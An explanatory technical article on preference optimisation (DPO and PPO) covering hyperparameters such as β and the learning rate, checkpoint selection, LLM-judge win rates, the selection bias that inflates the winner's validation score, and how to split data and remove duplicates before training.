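# Hyperparameters and checkpoint selection in preference optimisation

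## What preference optimisation trains, and what has to be chosen

Preference optimisation is a late stage in building a chat model. The model has already learned to predict text from a large corpus, and its developers have trained it to follow instructions using example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then trains the model to favour responses that people, or another model acting as a judge, preferred over alternatives. One widely used method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Lambert notes in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the developers of Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 used DPO or a variant of it.

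Hyperparameters are numbers that training does not adjust, so the developer has to set them. The most important here are the KL coefficient, written β, which is meant to keep the trained model near its starting point, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. The developer also has to decide when during training to save the model. Poor choices can leave the model worse than it was before preference optimisation.

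### From a preference pair to a trained model

A preference pair used for training consists of a prompt *x*, a chosen response *y_w* (the winner) and a rejected response *y_l* (the loser). Rafailov and colleagues evaluated two finished models with a comparison that has the same parts. The prompt was a forum post by a man who was about to propose to his girlfriend and was too nervous to sleep, and each model summarised it. One summary described his situation and said that he was asking how to relax. The other covered the same ground at greater length, with a remark about wanting to sleep tonight. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the first for its concision, so in a training pair the first summary would be *y_w* and the second *y_l*.

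Training starts from the SFT model, the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The developer makes two copies of it. Training changes one copy, and the other stays frozen as the reference model, against which the developer can measure how far the trained copy has moved.

The pairs can come from several sources. In the standard recipe, the SFT model writes two responses to each prompt and people mark the better one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had contractors rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs for each prompt. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, built some of their datasets without human labels. They sampled five responses per prompt from the SFT model, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the best and the worst. Labels are noisy whether they come from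 people or a model. The contractors who produced training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so another contractor would have reversed the preference in a fair share of the pairs.

### The objective and the DPO loss

DPO starts from an objective that earlier work on reinforcement learning already used. Training should find the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

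π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. The reward r(x, y) scores how good the response is. Nobody observes the reward directly, but the preferences are evidence about it. E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses that the trained model generates.

The KL divergence (KL) measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. One computes it by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Published figures follow two conventions. Rafailov and colleagues sum the divergence over the whole response, while Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, gives it per token (a token is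 a word or a piece of one). For a response of 200 tokens, the two figures differ by a factor of 200.

β is then the price of departure, in units of reward. At β = 0.1, a model at a KL divergence of 10 from the reference needs an average reward at least 1 higher to come out ahead. There are two reasons for charging anything at all. A learned reward is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty a model can collapse onto a handful of high-reward responses.

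For any given reward the objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best model, π*, takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by the exponential of reward over β. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. We can check this solution by rewriting the objective for each prompt as −β · KL( π ‖ π* ) + β log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. In theory, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01.

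As a recipe this is useless, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get round the problem by turning the formula inside out, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about paired comparisons, under which the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l is σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt enters, so the awkward term β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is σ(βΔ), where

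Δ = [ log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ] − [ log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x) ]

Δ is the margin: how much more the trained model favours the chosen over the rejected response than the reference model does, in log-probability. The DPO loss for one pair is

−log σ(βΔ)

and training lowers its average over the dataset. This is an ordinary classification loss. It needs four log-probabilities per pair, two from each model, and no separate reward model.

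Suppose that, for the forum post, the reference model gives the chosen summary a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40, so it favours the rejected summary by 2. The model being trained starts with the same log-probabilities, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, whatever β is. Later in training it gives −41 and −44, which favours the chosen summary by 3, so Δ is 5. For this same model, the loss is 0.47 at β = 0.1 but 0.67 at β = 0.01, barely below its starting value.

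Only the difference matters, so Δ would still be 5 if the trained model had given the two summaries log-probabilities of −45 and −48, even though both would be less likely than under the reference model. Lambert describes DPO lowering the probability of both responses in this way, with a larger drop for the rejected one.

The derivation gives the best model for a given β, assuming enough data and training that reaches the optimum. An actual run makes a limited number of updates on a limited set of pairs and stops before the optimum, at a point that depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

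### The same objective with a reward model

In the older method, developers first train a separate reward model on the preference pairs, with the loss −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ). They then generate responses to new prompts with the language model, score each response with the reward model, and update the language model by reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

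PPO maximises the same objective, but applies the KL term as an explicit penalty. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) add the reward model's score at the last token of the response and penalise every token by β times the difference between its log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model. They used a β of 0.05, lowered it to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models, and also tried 0.01 and 0.025.

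In practice, PPO and DPO differ in whose responses they use. PPO penalises the model for departing from the reference model in text it has just generated, so training produces a running estimate of the KL divergence. DPO uses a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, and never samples from the model being trained. Its β multiplies Δ inside the loss, and the procedure doesn't measure the divergence unless someone adds that measurement. The shared symbol and derivation are not a good reason to reuse a β value from one method in the other.

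### What happens in a training run

A language model computes its probabilities from a very large number of values, called parameters, which training changes a little at a time. At each step, the software computes the average loss on a batch of preference pairs, then the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The learning rate scales that move. If it is too small, the model barely changes during the run, and if it is too large, the updates overshoot and can damage abilities the model already had.

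An epoch is one pass through the training pairs. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical set-up in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, running DPO for one epoch on each of two public datasets. With batches of 128 pairs, an epoch took 469 steps on the smaller dataset, which had 60,000 pairs, and a little over 2,000 steps on the larger one, which had 258,622.

The learning rate usually varies during a run according to a schedule, and the rate a paper reports is normally the peak. Mahadik and colleagues raised the rate from zero over the first tenth of the steps, the warm-up, and then lowered it linearly. Their main grid used peaks of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the preceding supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues had used 10⁻⁶ with a warm-up of 150 steps, and a β of 0.1, or 0.5 for summarisation.

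A checkpoint is the model saved at one training step. Mahadik and colleagues saved one every 200 steps on the larger dataset and also evaluated the final model. Intermediate checkpoints are harder to interpret because the learning rate schedule depends on the planned length of the run. At step 1,000 of a 2,000-step run, the learning rate is still well above zero, whereas a run planned for 1,000 steps would have lowered it by then, so the two models differ even though both have seen the same number of pairs.

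The random seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, which determines arbitrary details such as the order of the pairs. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, yet two runs that differ only in the seed produce somewhat different models and scores. Repeating a configuration (one combination of hyperparameters, such as a learning rate with a β) under several seeds shows how large that difference is. Kruzhilov ran most settings with five seeds. Mahadik and colleagues had the resources to run only one per configuration, and they acknowledge that their results don't estimate this variation.

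### How results are scored

The training loss is a poor guide to whether people would like the model's responses, so developers have the model write responses and compare them with others. The usual measure is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a comparison response, with ties counting as half a win. The judge is now usually another language model, because human judges are slow and expensive.

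Rafailov and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 can stand in for human raters by having both compare DPO's summaries of forum posts with PPO's. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 67% to 70% of comparisons, and the humans agreed with each other on 65%. However, rewording GPT-4's prompt changed which method won overall. DPO's win rate was 58% with human raters, 54% with GPT-4 when the prompt asked for concision as well as coverage, and 47% when it asked only about coverage.

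Judges also tend to favour longer responses. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model with GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions, and the judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, gives a probability that the model's response is better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. To correct for this, the paper fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the response, the difference in length between the two responses, and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. After the correction, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the ranking of models came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between anonymous models (the rank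 correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98).

Arena-Hard uses harder prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts down to 500, most of them technical problems. The judge compares the model's response with a baseline's on a five-point scale, and sees every pair in both orders because judges can favour whichever response comes first. In the original version the baseline is an early GPT-4. Mahadik and colleagues replaced it with the SFT model each run started from, so 50% means no improvement. They made the same substitution in MT-Bench, an older set of 80 questions normally graded from 1 to 10. Scores from the two versions of a benchmark are not comparable, although they share a name.

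An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, summarises results against many opponents in one number. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. A lead of D points corresponds to a win probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. For a model with 4 billion parameters, Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO at its best settings raised the rating by 176 points over the SFT model, so the DPO model would be expected to win 73.3% of direct comparisons between the two. They simulated the ratings without new human votes using *JudgeArena*, an open-source framework from Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) that combines existing human votes with a judge model's verdicts on the new model.

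Fixed-answer benchmarks need no judge. GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics test problems, and a response is correct only if its final answer exactly matches the stored one. HellaSwag gives several endings to a passage and checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the right one. These tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether preference optimisation has harmed a skill. They provide little evidence of whether a reader would prefer one explanation, or one summary of a forum post, to another.

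### Three splits and sixty candidates

A developer also has to decide which data to use for each measure. The training split supplies the pairs used to compute the loss. The validation split is held out from training and used to choose among the trained models. The test split is held out from both training and selection, and is used only to report how well the chosen model performs. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts, and had people compare models on test prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

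Whether data counts as validation or test data depends on how it is used, whatever it is called. Someone who selects the checkpoint with the highest AlpacaEval 2 score has used AlpacaEval 2 as validation data, even if the paper presents it as the test set.

The number of models to choose from grows quickly. Four learning rates and three values of β make 12 configurations, each with its own training run. Five checkpoints from each run make 60 candidates for the final model. Five is not many. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, scored four intermediate checkpoints and the final one in each run. For their 4-billion-parameter model, Mahadik and colleagues evaluated about 11 checkpoints for each of 18 configurations, which gave close to 200 candidates. The extra checkpoints need no extra training, but each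 one has to generate responses for the judge to evaluate. Evaluation took about 29% of the computing time that Mahadik and colleagues report.

The developer reports one of the 60 candidates in the modest search, normally the one with the highest validation score. That score is likely to be higher than the model would get on new prompts.

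## Why the score used for choosing comes out too high

Suppose a developer runs DPO under 20 configurations and scores each final model on the same 500 validation prompts. The best one has a win rate of 56% against the SFT model. It will probably do worse on 500 new prompts, even if they are no harder and the judge is the same. The selection bias is the amount by which the winner's score on the selection data exceeds its expected score on new data. Economists call the same effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

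### From random error to bias

A candidate's true quality here means the win rate it would get with the same judge on an unlimited supply of prompts like the validation prompts. Its measured win rate is that quality plus an error. Much of the error comes from the sample of prompts, since 500 prompts may include unusually many coding questions, which one candidate handles well. Random variation in the responses and inconsistent verdicts from the judge on the same pair add to it. For a candidate picked in advance, the error averages out to zero, so its score is an unbiased estimate.

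Suppose three checkpoints have the same true win rate of 52%, but their measured win rates have errors of −1, +0.5 and +2.5 points. They score 51%, 52.5% and 54.5%. The developer keeps the third and records 54.5% for a model that is no better than the other two. A different checkpoint might score highest on another sample of prompts, but probably also because of a positive error.

The argument also holds when the candidates differ in quality. On any sample of prompts, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate. Averaged over many samples, the best candidate's score equals its true quality, so the highest score is on average at least that quality, and the winner can be no better than the best candidate. The winner's score therefore overstates its true quality on average, unless luck never changes which candidate wins.

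A fresh test split removes this bias because its prompts played no part in the choice. Random errors in the winner's validation score helped it get chosen, but the errors in its test score are independent of those and average out to zero. This works only if the developer chooses one candidate before looking at the test scores.

*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, uses separate data for choosing a checkpoint and for testing it. It trains with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning related to PPO, and saves a checkpoint at every step. To choose among them, the researchers generated a new set of questions, independently of the round that produced the training data, and removed any question that also appeared in training. They kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on this set, which shares no items with the four test benchmarks. That checkpoint's accuracy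 on the selection set is probably still too high, but the selection doesn't inflate its benchmark results.

An unbiased score can still be noisy. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores higher on a small set of questions. Statistically, this is much the same problem as choosing a checkpoint. When they scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions not used for selection, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared. The typical error of a single estimate fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain.

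Testing on new prompts also leaves some errors hidden. If the judge overrates long responses, a checkpoint that won because its responses were long will score just as well on the test split. A lucky random seed can also produce a model that is actually better and scores well on the test split, but someone who reruns the configuration with another seed should expect a lower score.

### How large the bias is

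Suppose there are K equally good candidates, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Then

expected excess = σ · c_K

where c_K is the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for a single candidate, about 1.16 for 5, 1.87 for 20 and 2.16 for 40. The growth slows down quickly, so going from 5 candidates to 20 adds more bias than going from 20 to 40.

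For a win rate p measured on n prompts, σ is √(p(1 − p)/n), ignoring ties. At a win rate of 50% on 500 prompts, that is about 2.2 percentage points. If 20 candidates are all exactly as good as the SFT model, the highest-scoring one should then show a win rate of about 54.2% against it, which is about 4.2 points too high. Four times as many prompts would halve this excess, which is one consideration in deciding how large the validation split should be.

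The bias can also distort a comparison between two methods. Suppose researchers try 20 candidates for their new method and 5 for the baseline, and report the best validation score of each. The baseline's score is too high by about 2.6 points and the new method's by 4.2, so the new method appears to be 1.6 points better even if the two are identical. Unequal tuning is a common problem in published work.

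Even a single candidate's score is biased upward if the developer keeps the candidate only when it scores above a threshold. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes a model worse by exactly one standard deviation of the score's error. The change looks like an improvement about one time in six, and when it does, its score is too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. With 500 prompts, a DPO model with a true win rate of 47.8% against the SFT model fits this case. In the runs where it scores above 50% and the developer ships it, its average score is 51.2%.

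### Errors that candidates share

The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is rarely true within one search. The candidates answer the same prompts, start from the same SFT model, and are judged against the same comparison responses. If the sample contains many prompts on which the comparison response is weak, every candidate's win rate rises, but no candidate gains an advantage over the others.

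Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two candidates. We can split each error into a part that all candidates share, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to the candidate, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part averages zero and cancels when candidates are compared, so only the specific part causes selection bias. The expected excess becomes σ · c_K · √(1 − ρ).

| Equally good candidates | c_K | Excess at ρ = 0 | Excess at ρ = 0.5 | Excess at ρ = 0.8 |
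|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The excesses are in percentage points, for a win rate of 50% on 500 prompts.

A developer can estimate ρ from existing verdicts. When two candidates both have a win rate near 50%, and the judge's verdicts on them differ for a share q of the prompts, ρ is 1 − 2q. Two checkpoints with opposite verdicts on 30% of prompts therefore have a ρ of 0.4. Verdicts usually differ less often than that for checkpoints saved a few steps apart, and more often for models trained at very different learning rates. So 60 checkpoints from 12 runs produce less bias than 60 independent candidates would.

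In Hu and Tang's runs, the specific part made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain over the current instructions. That corresponds to a ρ of 0.4 to 0.56, which reduces the bias by between a quarter and a third. Their candidates were prompt rewrites for an unchanged model, so the range is only a rough guide for a DPO search.

### Real differences between candidates

If one candidate is far better than the rest, it will win on almost any sample of prompts, so luck has little effect on the choice. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues simulated two models on 500 tasks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). When the true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was about 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the rates were 50% and 60%, the bias fell to less than a hundredth of a point.

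With many candidates, the selection bias depends on how widely their true qualities are spread compared with the errors. Hu and Tang give a formula for the case where both follow normal distributions. If true quality has standard deviation s and the candidate-specific error has standard deviation e, the measured scores have standard deviation √(s² + e²), and the winner's score exceeds the average candidate's by c_K times this standard deviation. A share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real, and the rest is selection bias.

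Suppose s and e are both 2.2 points and there are 20 candidates. The winner's score will be about 5.9 points above the average. Half of that is bias, which is 3.0 points rather than 4.2, and the other half is real improvement over a typical candidate. If s doubles and e stays the same, the bias drops to 1.9 points and the real gain rises to about 7.5. Searching is therefore still worthwhile, even though selection bias makes the winner's score unreliable.

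*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) introduces variants of DPO that also use ratings of the responses. To set a hyperparameter of one variant, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each of five values, measured each model's win rate against the reference model on AlpacaEval, and used the best value in their other experiments. One value gave a win rate of only 2.4%. The other four gave 17.7%, 19.1%, 19.6% and 23.5%, each with a standard error of about 1.4 points.

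The variance of those four scores is about 6.1, whereas error alone would produce about 2.0, so roughly two thirds of the variation is real. The winner leads the average of the four by 3.5 points. Removing a third of that lead lowers its expected win rate on new prompts from the measured 23.5% to about 22.3%. This calculation is rough because four scores are too few to estimate a spread well, and it treats the errors as independent although all the models answered the same instructions. Still, it supports the choice of hyperparameter and suggests that the measured win rate may be too high.

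The calculation has to exclude the failed value. Including it would greatly inflate the estimated spread of true quality and shrink the estimated bias to 0.2 points, even though a model with a win rate of 2.4% was never close to being chosen. DPO searches often contain failures like this. In the grid that Mahadik and colleagues ran on their 4-billion-parameter model, the best configuration scored 295 Elo points above the worst, and the worst ones fell below the SFT model. A wide range of scores across the whole grid is therefore weak evidence that the top few candidates differ.

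Shared errors and real differences in quality can together make the bias much smaller, as large public leaderboards show. Xu and colleagues examined 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, where the two leaders scored 79.2%. If all 173 had been equally good, with independent errors, the winning score would have been about 4.9 points too high, but Xu and colleagues estimate that it was 0.9 points too high.

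The estimate comes from the bootstrap, which needs only the existing task-by-task results. The method draws a random sample of the tasks, with replacement (268 draws for a benchmark of 500), and ranks the systems on that sample. It then records how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds that system's score on the full set. The average excess over thousands of samples, scaled down to allow for the smaller number of tasks, is the estimated bias. This was 0.54 points for AlpacaEval 2, with 208 models and 805 instructions, and 3.86 points for a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

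To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the systems on one half of each benchmark and rescored the winner on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was too high by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.7. It can also overcorrect, as in the simulation with a gap of 10 points, where it took 0.18 points off a score that had almost no bias. A developer who has run out of unused prompts could apply the correction to the candidates in a DPO search, though a test split is simpler and does not depend on the statistical assumptions.

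### Evidence from experiments

The usual machine learning reference for this problem is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. Cawley and Talbot showed that choosing hyperparameters can fit noise in the validation data, just as training a model was already known to fit noise in the training data.

Their demonstration used a small classifier and an artificial problem for which they could generate unlimited data. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each. On each one, they adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to minimise the cross-validation error, which comes from training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation. Averaged over the datasets, this error fell at every step. The true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

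The extra searching made the chosen model itself worse, which is a more serious problem than an inflated score. Choosing at random among equally good candidates does no harm, but an optimiser that keeps adjusting several hyperparameters can move away from good settings in response to noise in the score. Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias. They also found that the effects were often as large as the differences between learning algorithms, so the way researchers tuned the algorithms could make a comparison between them wrong.

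A search over 12 DPO configurations is much coarser than that, and language models are very different from classifiers trained on 64 examples. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) reports a measurement closer to this case. It covers 75 completed fine-tuning runs from 24 configurations, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained on mathematics or commonsense questions. Each run had 10, 11 or 31 saved checkpoints.

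For each run, they split the test questions at random into two halves and found the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half. They then compared its accuracy with the final checkpoint's on both halves. They repeated this with the halves swapped, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. Each half contained 250 questions for one mathematics benchmark, about 660 for the other (GSM8K), and 2,000 for the commonsense tasks.

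On the half of the data used for choosing, the selected checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate than the final one. On the other half, it was 0.05 points more accurate, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Nearly all of the apparent gain was therefore selection bias. There may still be a small real gain, but keeping the final checkpoint would have worked about as well.

When Chang and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using all the test questions, it beat the final one by 0.97 points on those same questions. Someone who used the test set both to choose and to report would have published that figure. Selection bias alone should produce a gain of about 0.9 points, because doubling the number of questions should divide a bias of 1.3 points by √2.

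Chang and colleagues applied the same test to a rule that doesn't use the correct answers. It picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints of the run. This rule gained 0.28 points on the half used for choosing and lost 0.03 on the other. The bias is smaller, but it shows that test questions can influence the selection even when the correct answers are hidden.

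These were supervised runs, scored by exact match with a stored answer, so the figures don't carry over directly to DPO or PPO. The bias may well be larger in preference optimisation, because a typical judged benchmark has only 500 or 800 prompts and the judge's inconsistency adds to the error. But real differences between checkpoints may also be larger, because over-optimisation can lower quality late in a run and leave an earlier checkpoint better than the last one. A developer can check this for a DPO run by repeating the matched-half test on its validation verdicts, which requires no further training or judging.

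### When reusing a test set does little harm

Two studies from 2019 found that benchmarks used by thousands of researchers for years were much less misleading than we would expect if choosing on a test set inflates the scores.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image-classification benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They concluded that the drop came from slightly harder images rather than from years of accumulated selection bias. If researchers had been fitting the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most, but models that had done better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones, and by a wider margin.

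The other study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019), covers more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Contestants can submit many times and see their score on a public set, but a private set, used once at the end, determines the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private scores and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

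The formula for selection bias predicts this for ImageNet. The old evaluation set had 50,000 images, so at an accuracy of 75% the standard deviation of the error is about 0.2 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score only 0.6 points too high, and the classifiers compared differed by more than 20 points. With 500 prompts, that standard deviation is more than ten times as large.

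The harm from reusing a selection set is easy to measure when the set is small. Hu and Tang's systems tested every new rewrite on the same questions for up to 20 rounds. With 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. They found the same pattern in GEPA, an existing prompt-search program. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, GEPA's score on 16 validation questions rose by 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2 points.

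Close competition also inflates the top score, even on a larger set. Xu and colleagues estimate that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified is inflated by 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

The reassuring results from image classification and Kaggle therefore apply to preference optimisation when either the test set or the real difference between candidates is large. A developer can safely use a few hundred heavily reused prompts to rule out a learning rate that has wrecked the model, but those prompts are of little use for choosing between two neighbouring checkpoints whose win rates differ by one point.

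## Dividing the data before training

The developer should divide the prompts into training, validation and test splits before the first run, and save a record of each prompt's split. Dropping odd-looking validation prompts becomes tempting after a few runs, when the developer can already see which candidates the change would favour.

Developers need to divide the data before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because SFT and preference optimisation often share prompts. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used all 9,500 prompts of the No Robots dataset for both SFT and DPO. If the developer holds a prompt out of DPO only, the SFT model may already have trained on it. With PPO, the held-out prompts also have to stay out of the reward model's training data.

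### Keeping related prompts together

Developers should divide the data by prompt rather than by preference pair. A contractor who ranks nine responses to a prompt produces 36 pairs. If the developer shuffles the pairs and sets aside a tenth for validation, nearly every such prompt will appear in both the training and validation sets, and the validation loss will partly measure memorisation.

Reworded prompts cause the same problem, and public datasets contain many of them because rewriting existing questions is an easy way to get more. The mathematics data that Chang and colleagues used had 3,000 records but only 2,421 original questions. They computed a hash of each original question, which is a number that depends only on its text, and used it to assign the question and all its variants to either training or validation. About a tenth went to validation, giving 305 records from 244 questions.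 A hash is better than a random draw here because each question gets the same assignment every time someone rebuilds the dataset.

Sometimes the data should be split by a larger unit than the prompt. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) has 8,910 fine-tuning examples for one of its base models, but they are reports about only 99 models. Holding out a random tenth of the examples would have tested reports on models already covered in training. The researchers instead kept separate models for validation and used the score on those to pick the fine-tuning checkpoint from which DPO started. For a product with many customers, the equivalent is to hold out all the data from some customers.

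### Finding near-duplicates and benchmark prompts

Grouping works only when the dataset records which prompts are related. The developer has to search for any other overlap between the splits, and between the training data and any benchmark used later. For example, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the paper on the Tülu 2 models, reports that UltraFeedback, the preference data used for DPO, included prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the paper's benchmarks.

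To find benchmark prompts that had leaked into the training data for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues looked for runs of eight consecutive tokens shared by a benchmark prompt and a training prompt. They counted a benchmark prompt as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in runs shared with the same training prompt. They compared only prompts because developers often regenerate the responses. The method caught mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers, which a search for identical text would miss. They removed 11.3% of the records in NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset, because they overlapped with the MATH benchmark.

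A paraphrased prompt may not share any eight-token run with the original, so token matching can miss it. The usual remedy is to convert each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flag pairs whose embeddings are close. Lambert and colleagues tried this and found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question on the same topic. Others use embeddings in addition to token matching. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for exact and eight-token matches followed by an embedding search. *Optimsyn* (2026) applies exact, five-token and embedding matching between validation and test data, then removes validation examples that are too similar. Each false match removes one training or validation prompt, so a developer with plenty of prompts can use a strict threshold. False matches are a bigger problem when matching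 short token runs in mathematics, where Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, had to ignore matches made up mostly of single-character tokens.

Lambert and colleagues acted only when a training dataset overlapped with more than 2% of a benchmark's prompts. That threshold is lenient for choosing between close candidates, because 2% of 500 prompts is 10 prompts, enough to move a score by up to two points. Developers can easily remove every match for their own validation and test splits. Testing the search is also worthwhile. Chang and colleagues planted known duplicates in their data, and the search found them while flagging none of the 5,819 real test questions. It still could not rule out paraphrases or questions in the base model's pretraining data.

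### Held-out pairs and held-out prompts

In preference optimisation, "validation data" can mean held-out preference pairs or held-out prompts. With held-out pairs, the developer computes the DPO loss, or the share of pairs with a positive margin, without generating any text. Held-out prompts need no responses or labels in advance, because the model generates a response to each and a judge or reward model scores it.

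*Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) mentions both as possible measures of how well a model is aligned, and notes that the value it assigns to a source of preference data depends on the measure. The two can disagree because the loss concerns only the relative probability of two existing responses, and the trained model may write neither. For example, *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that differ in the last stretch of pretraining and then go through the same later stages. One model, trained on safety data, ranked held-out UltraFeedback pairs about as accurately as its counterpart, but the two refused requests at different rates when writing their own responses.

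The same 500 prompts can serve both purposes if the developer keeps the preference pairs that go with them. The developer can also take prompts for generation from a product's logs, which may be much closer to the intended use than a public preference dataset.

### How many prompts to hold out

When choosing between two candidates, the standard error of the difference between their win rates matters more than the standard error of either win rate. If the judge's verdicts on the two candidates differ for a share q of n prompts, and both win rates are near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about √(q/n). The table gives both kinds of standard error in percentage points, assuming that q is 30% and that one candidate's true win rate is 2 points higher.

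| Prompts | Standard error of a win rate | Standard error of the difference | Chance that the better candidate scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 70% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 88% |

These figures assume unrelated prompts. Five rewordings of one question carry much less information than five questions.

Holding out 1,000 prompts from a dataset of 60,000 removes less than 2% of the training data, so most of the added work is in evaluation. A search with 60 candidates and 500 validation prompts needs 30,000 responses and at least as many verdicts. The test split is needed only for evaluating the chosen model and perhaps a baseline or two, so it can be larger than the validation split with little extra work.

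Chang and colleagues also measured how much a larger validation set improves the choice of checkpoint in their supervised runs. They chose checkpoints by validation accuracy and scored them on separate test questions. Across 60 mathematics runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 310 raised test accuracy by 0.32 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56). Across 12 new runs on commonsense questions, increasing it from 32 to 1,024 raised test accuracy by 0.87 points (0.55 to 1.32).

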